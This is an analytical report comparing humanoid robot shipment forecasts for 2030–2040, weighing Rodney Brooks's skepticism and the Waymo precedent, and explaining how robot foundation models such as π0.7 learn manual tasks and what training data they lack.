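Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gives the most cautious recent forecast for 2035. The firm expects the market to take off only in 2032, and even that depends on better AI, clearer regulation and robots that are worth their cost. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* reports the bank's June 2026 forecast for China, which excludes prototypes and robots that makers keep for their own use. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports a forecast for 2040 from the market-research firm Berg Insight.

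Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) and ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) made forecasts that are now old enough to check. The Star's *Three billion humanoid robots in service worldwide by 2060?* (2025) reports a more recent forecast from Bank of America, and Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026) reports one from Goldman Sachs. Both can be compared with earlier forecasts from the same banks.

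| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Shipments in 2030 | Shipments in 2035 | Shipments in 2040 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, by Du and Isayama | January 2024 | | 1.4 million | | |
| Omdia | July 2024 | 38,000 | | | Over 10,000 by 2027 |
| ABI Research | October 2024 | 182,000 | | | 1,000 in 2025 |
| Bank of America, in The Star | March 2025 | 1 million | | | |
| Goldman Sachs, in Deep News | February 2026 | | | | 51,000 in 2026, 76,000 in 2027 |
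| Bank of America Institute | March 2026 | 1.2 million | 10 million | | 90,000 in 2026, 290,000 in 2027 |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | | Over 700,000 | | |
| IDTechEx, in Malinga | May 2026 | | | | About 1.8 million in 2036 |
| Morgan Stanley, China only, in Global Times | June 2026 | 446,000 | | | 50,000 in 2026 |
| Berg Insight, in I-Connect007 | 2026 | | | 26 million | |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 2026 | 1 million | 10 million | 30 million | |
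| Roland Berger, optimistic | 2026 | 3 million | 30 million | 60 million | |

The forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of more than forty, and price explains little of the difference. Interact Analysis expects revenue of about $15 billion from 700,000 robots, or roughly $21,000 each. Roland Berger's baseline is $300 billion from 10 million robots, or $30,000 each, which is about fourteen times as many sales at a higher price. The two firms disagree about how many customers will have work that a humanoid can do.

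Goldman Sachs's forecast for humanoid production in 2035 has hardly changed since January 2024, when it was about 1.4 million. In *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026), the bank expects Korean companies to make, or supply parts for, 412,000 humanoids in 2035, or 30% of world production, which implies a total of about 1.4 million.

### Checking the growth rates

According to I-Connect007, Berg Insight expects shipments to grow from 16,000 in 2026 to 26.0 million in 2040, at 63.7% a year. Those numbers don't fit together:

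16,000 × 1.637¹⁴ = about 15.9 million

16,000 × 1.637¹⁵ = about 26.0 million

2026 to 2040 is only fourteen years, so growth would have to be nearly 70% a year. The starting year is probably 2025, because Berg's forecast for mobile-network subscriptions used by humanoids starts then, and its stated growth rate is correct over fifteen years. Other estimates also put 2025 production at about 16,000. Starting from 2025, growth of 63.7% gives about 26,000 shipments in 2026, but manufacturers had already passed 38,000 by the end of September.

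Bank of America's 86% growth rate is its annual average for 2025–2035. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mistakenly applies it to the years 2026–2030, when the bank's figures imply 91%. The bank expects growth to slow sharply over the decade, with sales more than quadrupling in 2026 but growing by only 43% in 2035.

### How many robots would be in use

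Bank of America's yearly figures give a somewhat larger working stock for 2030 than the 2.4 million that smooth growth would produce. With a five-year life, it consists of the robots sold from 2026 onwards:

90,000 + 290,000 + 500,000 + 800,000 + 1,200,000 = 2.88 million

That falls within industrial use, which starts at 1 million, if at least 35% of the robots do regular productive work. The same calculation gives 26 million for 2035, twice the 13 million that Morgan Stanley expected to be in use by then, according to Investing.com's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025).

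Bank of America also expects 300 million humanoids in use by 2040, which would be workforce scale. To get there, growth in shipments would have to speed up again after 2035. If each robot lasts five years, manufacturers would need to sell all 300 million between 2036 and 2040. Starting from 10 million in 2035, sales would have to grow by about 67% a year and reach some 130 million in 2040, well above the 90 million or so cars the world makes each year. Even if no robots wore out, sales would have to grow by about 63% a year. If robots lasted five years and sales kept growing at the 43% forecast for 2035, about 166 million would be in use in 2040, which is still workforce scale but little more than half of the bank's figure.

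Berg's forecast implies a much smaller stock. If shipments rise by 63.7% a year to 26 million in 2040, shipments from 2036 to 2040 total about 61 million, towards the upper end of industrial use. Berg also expects 50.6 million mobile subscriptions for humanoids in 2040, which fits a stock of that size if about five in six robots have one.

Two other forecasts fall very close to a boundary between levels. If Morgan Stanley's forecast shipments for China grow smoothly from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030, they total about 990,000, just short of the threshold for industrial use. Roland Berger's baseline gives about 101 million robots in 2040, just over the threshold for workforce scale. A small change in the assumed service life, or in the share of robots doing useful work, would move either forecast across its boundary.

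### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2024 Omdia expected yearly shipments to pass 10,000 by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, so the market reached Omdia's 2030 figure about four years early. ABI Research's forecast was further off over a shorter period. In October 2024 it expected 1,000 shipments in 2025, and the actual number was about 16 times that, or about 7 times on the IFR's narrower count. Its forecast of 182,000 for 2030 could still be right, since shipments would have to grow by only about 63% a year from their 2025 level.

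The banks also raised their forecasts. Du and Isayama quadrupled Goldman Sachs' 2035 figure within a year of the bank's first estimate. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast 14,000 shipments in China that year. It later raised the forecast to 28,000, and then to 50,000 in June.

Not every forecast is too low. Bank of America's forecast of 18,000 humanoids for 2025, reported in Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*, was slightly above most later counts. Its forecast of 90,000 for 2026 looks too high. Unless the Chinese industry group's higher count is correct, manufacturers would need to ship about 52,000 humanoids in the fourth quarter to reach it, more than three times as many as in the third. Goldman Sachs' forecast of 51,000 fits Counterpoint's count much better. Shipments in 2027 will be a useful test, because Goldman Sachs forecasts 76,000 and Bank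 of America 290,000. Third-quarter shipments correspond to roughly 64,000 a year, which is much closer to Goldman Sachs' forecast.

Errors as large as ABI's are easy to make in a tiny market, because a single company can make a forecast badly wrong. In 2025, Unitree alone shipped more than five times ABI's forecast for the whole world. Percentage errors should shrink as the market grows, but the short record of past forecasts gives little reason to trust a forecast for 2035 to within a factor of ten.

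### Why high sales don't prove that robots are useful

Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications, or about 1,600 robots if total production was 16,000. Most of the rest went to research and entertainment. The firm attributes current demand to small deployments, subsidies and strategic partnerships. Omdia and ABI underestimated how many robots laboratories and event organisers would buy, but that is weak evidence about how many a warehouse would buy to save on wages.

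Investors can also keep production growing for some time even if the robots do little useful work. Berg valued the market for its first 16,000 humanoids at $890 million. Bank of America puts 2025 investment in humanoid companies at $4.3 billion, nearly five times as much. That much money lets manufacturers sell robots below cost or build them to collect training data.

State of AI, an investor-run report, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to make a product that customers needed. Its article *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says that investment instead roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. The article says the forecast was wrong about investors, but still considers the doubts about the product reasonable.

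Forecasts that separate sales by purpose are therefore the ones that matter for useful work. Bank of America Institute cites Counterpoint's estimate that 72% of humanoid installations in 2027 will be in logistics, car-making and other manufacturing. That share of the bank's own total would be about 209,000 robots in factories and warehouses, only a year after Counterpoint's analysts considered such deployments at the proof-of-concept stage. Interact Analysis expects real-world work to become the largest segment by 2035, which seems easier to believe.

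### What forecasting crowds expect

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a community estimate. Its forecasters aren't selling robots or advice about them, but few people answer some of the questions, and most of the robot questions are about what robots will be able to do. The user exmateriae lists several of these in *Questions by exmateriae*, with estimates from October 2026. Metaculus' question about price, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot ...*, has attracted more forecasters.

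| Question | Community estimate | Forecasters | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will robots on sale be able to build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 | 15 October 2026 |
| When will robots on sale be able to build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 | 15 October 2026 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 | 15 October 2026 |
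| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 | 15 October 2026 |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | 112 | 21 July 2026 |

Forecasts have moved in both directions since October 2025. In June 2026, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gave a median of August 2030, six months later than the October estimate. The estimated chance of a general-purpose robot under $20,000 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026.

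If robots could build a house unaided in 2032, Interact Analysis' forecast of 700,000 shipments in 2035 would look very low, because robots could presumably do many other jobs too. The chance of a $500 billion project also fits poorly with steady growth, since the parts for all 1.2 million humanoids in Bank of America's 2030 forecast would cost only about $20 billion at $17,000 each. But a robot could build one house long before robots can build many of them cheaply, and governments can announce a $500 billion project without spending the money. A handful of enthusiasts could also move the median by years when there are as few as 16 forecasters.

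In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally ...* (2024) expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for household tasks before 2031. In an earlier round, which closed in November 2024, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was 4.7 million. Both figures exceed the 2.9 million humanoids that Bank of America expects manufacturers to sell for all purposes before 2031. The bank's figure seems more plausible, since the bank expects industry and services to adopt humanoids first.

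A play-money market came closer to Bank of America's forecast, which adds up to about 400,000 robots. In June 2025, traders on *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* gave a 66% chance of at least 200,000 humanoids before 2028 and a 43% chance of at least 500,000. However, they also rated at least 10,000 robots more likely than at least 5,000, which is impossible, so small differences between their odds mean little.

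The crowd has been sceptical about Tesla's humanoids. In June 2025, 151 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) gave a median chance of 10% that the company would make 1,000 identical autonomous humanoids before 2028. That estimate predates the Fremont production line. In October 2025, 161 forecasters on a related question, shown on Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers ...* (2024), expected American consumers to be able to buy a Tesla humanoid in May 2029. They gave a 50% chance that the date would fall between July 2027 and June 2033.

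Professional forecasters disagree too. In comments on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a forecast of employment up to 2035, Nathan Metzger considers it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky regards humanoids as still experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy and use a lot of energy. Yann Riviere says that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots, however capable they were. At one robot per job, the entire world stock that Bank of America forecasts for 2030 would cover about two-fifths of those jobs.

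The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP, but its scenarios for 2030 are a poor guide to expert opinion on robots. Even the slowest scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people, only in a consistent environment and with occasional human help. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* argues that this scenario already assumes extremely fast progress. An expert who expects no useful household robots by 2030 would still have to choose it as the closest match, so choosing it doesn't show that an expert expects such robots.

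## The case that wide use is decades away

Rodney Brooks thinks that the forecasts of a fast build-up and the banks' forecasts of steady growth both start far too soon. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that he began building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992. His company Rethink Robotics later delivered thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies, mainly to factories. His present company, Robust AI, supplies wheeled robots to warehouses, so he also has a commercial interest in the question, though a different one from the humanoid makers'.

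### Four time scales

Brooks (2026) argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds: research, hype, deployment at scale and change in the whole economy.

A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and Bernard Widrow had something close to today's version by 1960, but neural networks didn't overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012. Large language models took another decade. Once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements may arrive every six months, which makes the whole process look faster than it is.

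Hype can build within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly every bus with AI advertising had an ad for agents.

Deployment at scale begins once engineers have a solid product, and even for software it typically takes 20 years or more. Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, a free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Hardware takes longer because makers also need factories, supply chains and customer support. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment, as it did for home electricity and container shipping. By this estimate, even if a solid general-purpose robot went on sale in 2030, it would not be widely used until after 2050.

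### What one must believe to accept makers' claims

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks repeats his March 2025 prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Their dexterity may improve markedly by then and still fit that description. One of his reasons is that companies train robots on the wrong data, with too little information about touch.

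In January 2026 Brooks listed twelve things a person has to accept, all at once, to believe the heads of humanoid companies. Ten describe the robots of the time. None had demonstrated practical work, and the grasping in makers' videos was usually a very slow pinch. No maker had shown a hand manipulating several small objects at once or picking up something out of sight. People teleoperated the robots in live demonstrations, and makers planned to have them do the same in customers' homes. The robots were dangerous to stand near when they walked, and they ran for only minutes. They couldn't get up after a fall, recharge themselves or steady an elderly person.

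The last two items are the promises that these robots will do much of what people do within a few years and will spread far faster than any technology in history. One chief executive predicted that 10% of American households would have humanoids by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Bank of America's forecast implies fewer than 3 million worldwide by then.

The list is strong evidence against promises like that one, but weaker evidence against wide use by 2040. Longer battery life and automatic charging are ordinary engineering problems. Better control software might fix several of the other faults together, since slow grasping and dependence on teleoperation probably have the same cause. Factories also don't need everything on the list, since a robot that packs boxes behind a barrier doesn't have to be able to help someone out of bed.

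### From one good prototype to 100 million robots

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debates Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), a conversation in the magazine Asterisk. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He doesn't think today's humanoids are anywhere near that prototype, so by his estimate that period hasn't begun.

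Lee's main example is much simpler than a humanoid: a wheeled box, made by the delivery company Starship, that carries food along pavements at four miles an hour. Lee watched the robots at George Mason University, thought they worked well and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of reliability problems, the human labour needed for upkeep and thin profits. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds that every delivery by such robots involves at least three people: one to load the food, the customer who takes it out and a remote operator in case of trouble.

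Lee accepts that costs fall fairly predictably along learning curves once mass production is under way, but he worries more about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. If 100 million robots each broke down once a week, and a technician could repair 50 a week, the world would need 2 million technicians. If each robot broke down once a year, about 40,000 would be enough.

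According to Brooks, one of Rethink's Sawyer robots worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down. That is longer than the 26,000 hours Todd assumed in his cost estimate. But this is only one robot, and it had no legs to wear out, so it is weak evidence of how long the average humanoid would last.

Cotra replies that humanoids may be useless now because they have bad "brains" rather than bad bodies. If so, better AI could use the bodies that factories already make by the tens of thousands, and forecasters could extrapolate production growth as they do for solar panels. Lee agrees that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. The recent rise in shipments isn't yet much evidence against him, because most of the additional robots went to theme parks, shops and reception desks.

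### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a robot that for decades seemed nearly ready. Brooks told the magazine Luckbox (2019) that in 1987 a car that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had built and tested near Munich drove itself for ten miles on a freeway at over 55 miles an hour. Brooks's rule, based on this and other cases, is that a laboratory demonstration takes about 30 years to become a practical product.

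The idea of driverless cars reached the wider public in 2007, 20 years after that drive, when the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for them called the Urban Challenge. In 2012 Brooks rode along a Californian highway in a predecessor of the taxis that Waymo, Google's sister company, now runs. By 2017, 30 years after the Munich drive, car and technology executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Brooks collected twenty of their forecasts. By January 2026 the target dates of eighteen had passed, and none of those eighteen had come true.

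Waymo grew rapidly once its service worked. It went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr (*Waymo*). *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025 and service in 15 American cities by October 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, which add up to more than 3,600 cars, about twice the fleet of August 2025.

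Even so, 3,600 cars are roughly one in every 70,000 on American roads. Uber's customers took about 900 times as many trips as Waymo's in 2025. Growth has also slowed in California, Waymo's largest market. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that rides in California were 50% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there that quarter. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July after several safety incidents. Investors are still paying for the expansion. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

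What this precedent implies for robots depends on the starting year. Self-driving cars took 37 years to get from the Munich drive to 50,000 rides a week, but only 12 years from 2012, when neural networks became good at recognising objects in images. Brooks started building humanoids in 1992, so counting 30 years from then would have put practical humanoids in 2022. He would presumably start counting only when a robot demonstrates human-like dexterity, which hasn't happened.

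Brooks points out that a driver controls only three things (the steering, the engine's torque and the brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints. This suggests that robots will take longer than self-driving cars. But a robot that drops a box does far less damage than a car that hits a pedestrian, so companies could deploy robots that are less reliable than self-driving cars need to be.

### Why the last one per cent takes so long

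To raise a system from handling 99% of cases to 99.99%, engineers have to remove 99 of every 100 remaining failures. Lee says Waymo's software was handling about 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

The remaining failures have many causes, each rare. In *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks calls this a long tail of special cases that takes decades to find and fix. In one such case, outside his house, a Waymo car repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and Brooks had to stand in the car's way.

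Rare failures also take a lot of testing to find. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that:

failure rate < 3 ÷ n

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 100 tries takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If engineers change the software after a failure, they may have to start again, because the change may have broken something else. A small test fleet can spend years on these tests. Waymo averaged about 41,000 rides a day in 2025, so a fleet that busy could finish the 30,000-trial test in less than a day. Reliability should therefore improve faster as a fleet grows. This counts against Brooks's rule of thumb that a robot needs ten years or more after its laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9% reliability, and another ten for each additional nine.

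But some failures appear only at scale, when one event affects many machines at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many first requested confirmation from a person. Waymo's staff couldn't keep up with the requests, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

Waymo expanded before its cars reached 99.99% reliability, because people handle the cases the cars can't. Brooks reported a belief that the cars need remote help every few miles. Later figures from California's regulator show a much lower rate, which Hubbard gives as 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. This counts only stops and may miss quick confirmations, but it still amounts to help on about one ride in 25. Robot companies could expand in the same way, with a few people supervising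 many robots, long before the robots can work alone.

### How Brooks's predictions have turned out

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions, with dates, about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, and some also give a latest year.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
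| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | Hardly any city has considered it |
| Electric cars reach 30% of American car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| AI has a new "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
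| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He was far more accurate than the executives he was answering, but his record is weaker evidence that his decades-long rule is right. A "no earlier than" prediction can be proved too pessimistic only if the thing happens before the date, so someone who had answered "never" to everything would also have scored well. His predictions that something would happen by a given date are a better test, and some of those dates have already slipped. For example, he expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, and neither company in that business will manage that.

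Waymo is the main case in which Brooks was too pessimistic. He doesn't count its service as fully driverless, because people still step in, and he calls this kind of verdict "hemming and hawing". The promise was indeed for cars that needed no help. But a taxi with no driver and occasional remote help clearly counts as a working robot, and it is in use about eight years before his earliest date. He also underestimated Waymo's growth in 2026. In July he still expected it to finish the year in ten cities, but it had reached 15 by October. It would have to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong about 50 cities, so that prediction will probably hold.

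His predicted dates for dexterous hands don't put capable robots decades away. If the hands arrive after 2036 but by 2040, as his two predictions allow, most of the remaining delay before wide use would come from deploying the robots.

### Technologies that spread faster

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates that the running total of launches grew 38% a year, which fits if he included 11 flights of the larger Falcon Heavy. He calls that rate very high for any complex technology. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of the launches, which carried its Starlink satellites. Tesla and Hyundai similarly plan to be their own first customers for humanoids.

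The growth rate that Brooks calls surprising is close to the precedents cited by people who expect a fast build-up. Davidson and Hadshar's examples double every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. Manufacturers had delivered roughly 60,000 humanoids by September 2026. If that cumulative total grew by 38% a year, it would pass 1 million in 2035 and 100 million in 2049. If it tripled every year until 2029 and then grew by 40% a year, it would reach 100 million around 2042. Either way, fewer robots would be in regular work, because some would have worn out and others would be in laboratories or showrooms.

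War has produced much faster growth. Germany first used the V-2 rocket in combat in September 1944 and fired 3,172 at its enemies in about eight months, after more than a thousand test launches. Brooks accepts that a war can speed up deployment, though he thinks outside events usually delay it. Governments that saw robots as essential to winning a war might therefore deploy them faster than his rule predicts.

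Some software also spreads far faster than his 20 years. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine, had passed 1 billion monthly users nine months after its worldwide launch. It could spread this fast because people already used Google's search page and needed no new device. A robot company has to build and ship its robots first, but it can then send them new software over the internet. If Cotra is right that AI is the bottleneck, millions of poorly performing robots sold before 2030 could become useful within months of a breakthrough.

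### Whether advanced AI changes the pace

A reader asked Brooks whether generative AI might be shortening these cycles, perhaps to 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that the reader was making the same mistake as everyone else in his examples: "There is no reason to assume that this time is different". He attributed the belief to a wish to be living at a special moment.

That is a good reason to distrust enthusiasm, but it doesn't answer the argument, because people did nearly all the research and engineering in all his examples. AI that could do much of that work would be a relevant difference. Cotra expects that within ten years AI will learn unfamiliar physical tasks by reading textbooks and by trial and error. Lee concedes that smart enough AI would probably find a way to build capable robots, but thinks this might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to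 develop.

The clearest gains from AI so far are in software. Pichai said a team working on Google's Chrome browser was on course to finish a two-year job in three months with AI's help. That is a company's claim about unfinished work, and rewriting code is much easier to speed up than making robots durable. Engineers can simulate a new gripper overnight, but they still have to run real motors for a long time to learn how they wear out. Factories also have to be built, and customers have to reorganise their work.

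If AI shortens the research so much that a robot as capable and durable as Lee requires exists in 2030, the hundred-millionth robot would still come ten to twenty years later by his estimate, between 2040 and 2050. Todd guesses that superintelligence could speed this up two- to tenfold, which would cut Lee's range to between one and ten years.

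## Whether robots can learn general manual work

Cotra's suggestion that humanoids have bad "brains" rather than bad bodies can be partly tested, because companies now publish results for software that they hope will run any robot on any task. They train a single neural network on many jobs at once, with the aim that it will need little extra training for a new one. The network is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. By late 2026, the best of these models were reliable at some short tasks they had been trained on, but much less reliable at new tasks.

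### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model in detail. The researchers work for Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes software for other companies' robots. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Engineers start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text. π0.7, for example, starts from a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Such a model can find a shirt in a photograph and tell a sleeve from a collar, but it has not been trained to move a robot arm.

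Next, operators fold shirts over and over by teleoperation with a two-armed robot, and engineers use the recordings to train the network to predict each command to the arms. In simplified form, they adjust the model, π, to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

log π(next commands | recent images and joint angles, instruction)

The model scores well when it gives a high probability to what the operator actually did next.

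Two operators may fold a shirt differently, one starting with the left sleeve and the other with the right. A network that averaged their movements would send the grippers to the middle of the shirt. To avoid this, π0.7 has a second, smaller network that starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into one movement. This movement can start with either sleeve and should rarely be a blend of the two.

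Each prediction covers 50 commands, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the network predicts again from new images. This lets the robot correct its course two or three times a second.

Robots that learn by copying people have trouble recovering from their own mistakes. Skilled operators rarely leave a shirt in a tangle, so their recordings contain few examples of how to untangle one. After a small mistake, the robot faces a shirt unlike those in its training data, so its next prediction is worse and the errors build up.

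Reinforcement learning helps robots learn manual tasks. The robot attempts the task by itself, engineers score the attempts, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence introduced this method for its models in November 2025 and tuned separate versions for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

For π0.7, Ai and colleagues combined the results of that practice in one network, which they trained on good and poor demonstrations, failures and the specialist versions' own attempts. Labels gave each recording's length, the quality of the work on a scale of 1 to 5, and where the robot had made a mistake. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5, no mistakes and a speed close to that of the fastest recordings.

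An experiment with laundry showed that mediocre shirt-folding demonstrations are useful for training if they are labeled as mediocre. The team ranked its demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of them, once with labels and once without. Adding worse demonstrations could make the model worse when they were unlabeled, but the model kept improving when they were labeled.

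π0.7 can also work from pictures of its next goal. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters draws what the cameras should see shortly, such as a shirt with one side folded over, and π0.7 finds the movements that lead there. The generator was also trained on web images and videos of people, so it can draw objects and situations that are missing from the robot recordings. Running both models takes a lot of computing power. The generator takes 1.25 seconds per set of pictures on four data-centre chips, and π0.7 needs another chip.

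### What each source of data lacks

Teleoperation supplies the data that training requires, camera images paired with robot commands. But each hour of data takes up a robot and a skilled operator for an hour. Generalist, another company that trains general models for robots, says operators move slowly and stiffly because they can't feel what the robot touches, can't see well and work with a delay.

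Generalist records people working in "Data Hands", wearable grippers that capture video and small hand movements, according to Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels*. Someone wearing the grippers can fold a shirt at home with no robot present. The recordings show how a gripper should move but not how a particular robot should move its joints to produce that motion, so engineers still need some data from the robot itself.

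Ordinary video costs almost nothing, and YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, according to *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, a maker of package-sorting machines. He argues that software can't recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images, and he doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. He may be too pessimistic about large models. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its models gain the ability to transfer skills from human video to robots as they scale up, and the training data for π0.7 include first-person video recorded by people.

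Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but Goldberg says it is unreliable for handling objects, because tiny errors in modeling friction or how a surface bends can change whether a gripper holds a glass of water or drops it. Cloth is especially hard to simulate, since a simulated shirt can look right but slide or crease incorrectly.

Robots at work produce the most realistic data, and customers pay for the robots' time. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. But all of that data is about packages, and a company can collect data this way only once its robots are good enough to sell.

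| Source | Cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: a robot and an operator for every hour | Natural speed and, usually, touch |
| People wearing recording grippers | Lower: a person and a wearable device | The robot's own arms and joints |
| Ordinary video | Very low | Exact movements in three dimensions, and force |
| Simulation | Computer time and engineering | Accurate friction, contact and bending |
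| Robots at work | Customers pay for the robots' time | Variety, until robots can do many jobs |

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model. He cites this conversion without showing it, but the text part is easy to reproduce. Someone who reads 250 words a minute and never stops gets through:

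250 × 60 × 24 × 365 = about 131 million words a year

131 million × 100,000 years = about 13 trillion words

That is a realistic size for a large language model's training text. The largest teleoperation data set Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting enough robot data to match the language model's training data would take 100,000 years.

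Goldberg uses this number to show that the present way of collecting data is far too slow, not to forecast when general-purpose robots will arrive. He accepts that they will eventually come from learning on huge amounts of data. According to The Robot Report, he was partly answering technology leaders such as Musk and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who expect humanoids to do factory work or even surgery within a few years.

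Companies have collected data much faster than he assumed. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings (about 31 years) under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the company had over half a million hours (about 57 years), which cuts the gap from 100,000-fold to less than 2,000-fold.

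At 10,000 hours a week, closing the rest of the gap would take nearly 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven years. Generalist said in November that collection was accelerating, but its growth from 270,000 hours to half a million in five months averages only about 11,000 hours a week. Generalist's data also differ from the robot recordings Goldberg was counting. The company says the data behind its April 2026 model, GEN-1, came from people wearing devices, with no robot data until engineers adapted the model to a task.

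A large fleet of working robots would close the gap much faster. If 300,000 robots each worked eight hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of data in a single year. Three hundred thousand is about a tenth of the humanoids that would be in use in 2030 under Bank of America's forecast. This supports the case for a fast build-up, because robots barely good enough to sell would produce the data to make the next ones better. The benefit depends on the robots doing varied work, though, because a million hours of sorting packages probably wouldn't teach a robot much about handling shirts.

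Goldberg wants companies to start that process by combining learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which separately tested modules handle tasks such as planning movements and filtering noise. He says Ambi works this way and that he has been told Waymo does too. Ambi's success gives him a commercial reason to favour the method, but he has also seen it work for customers.

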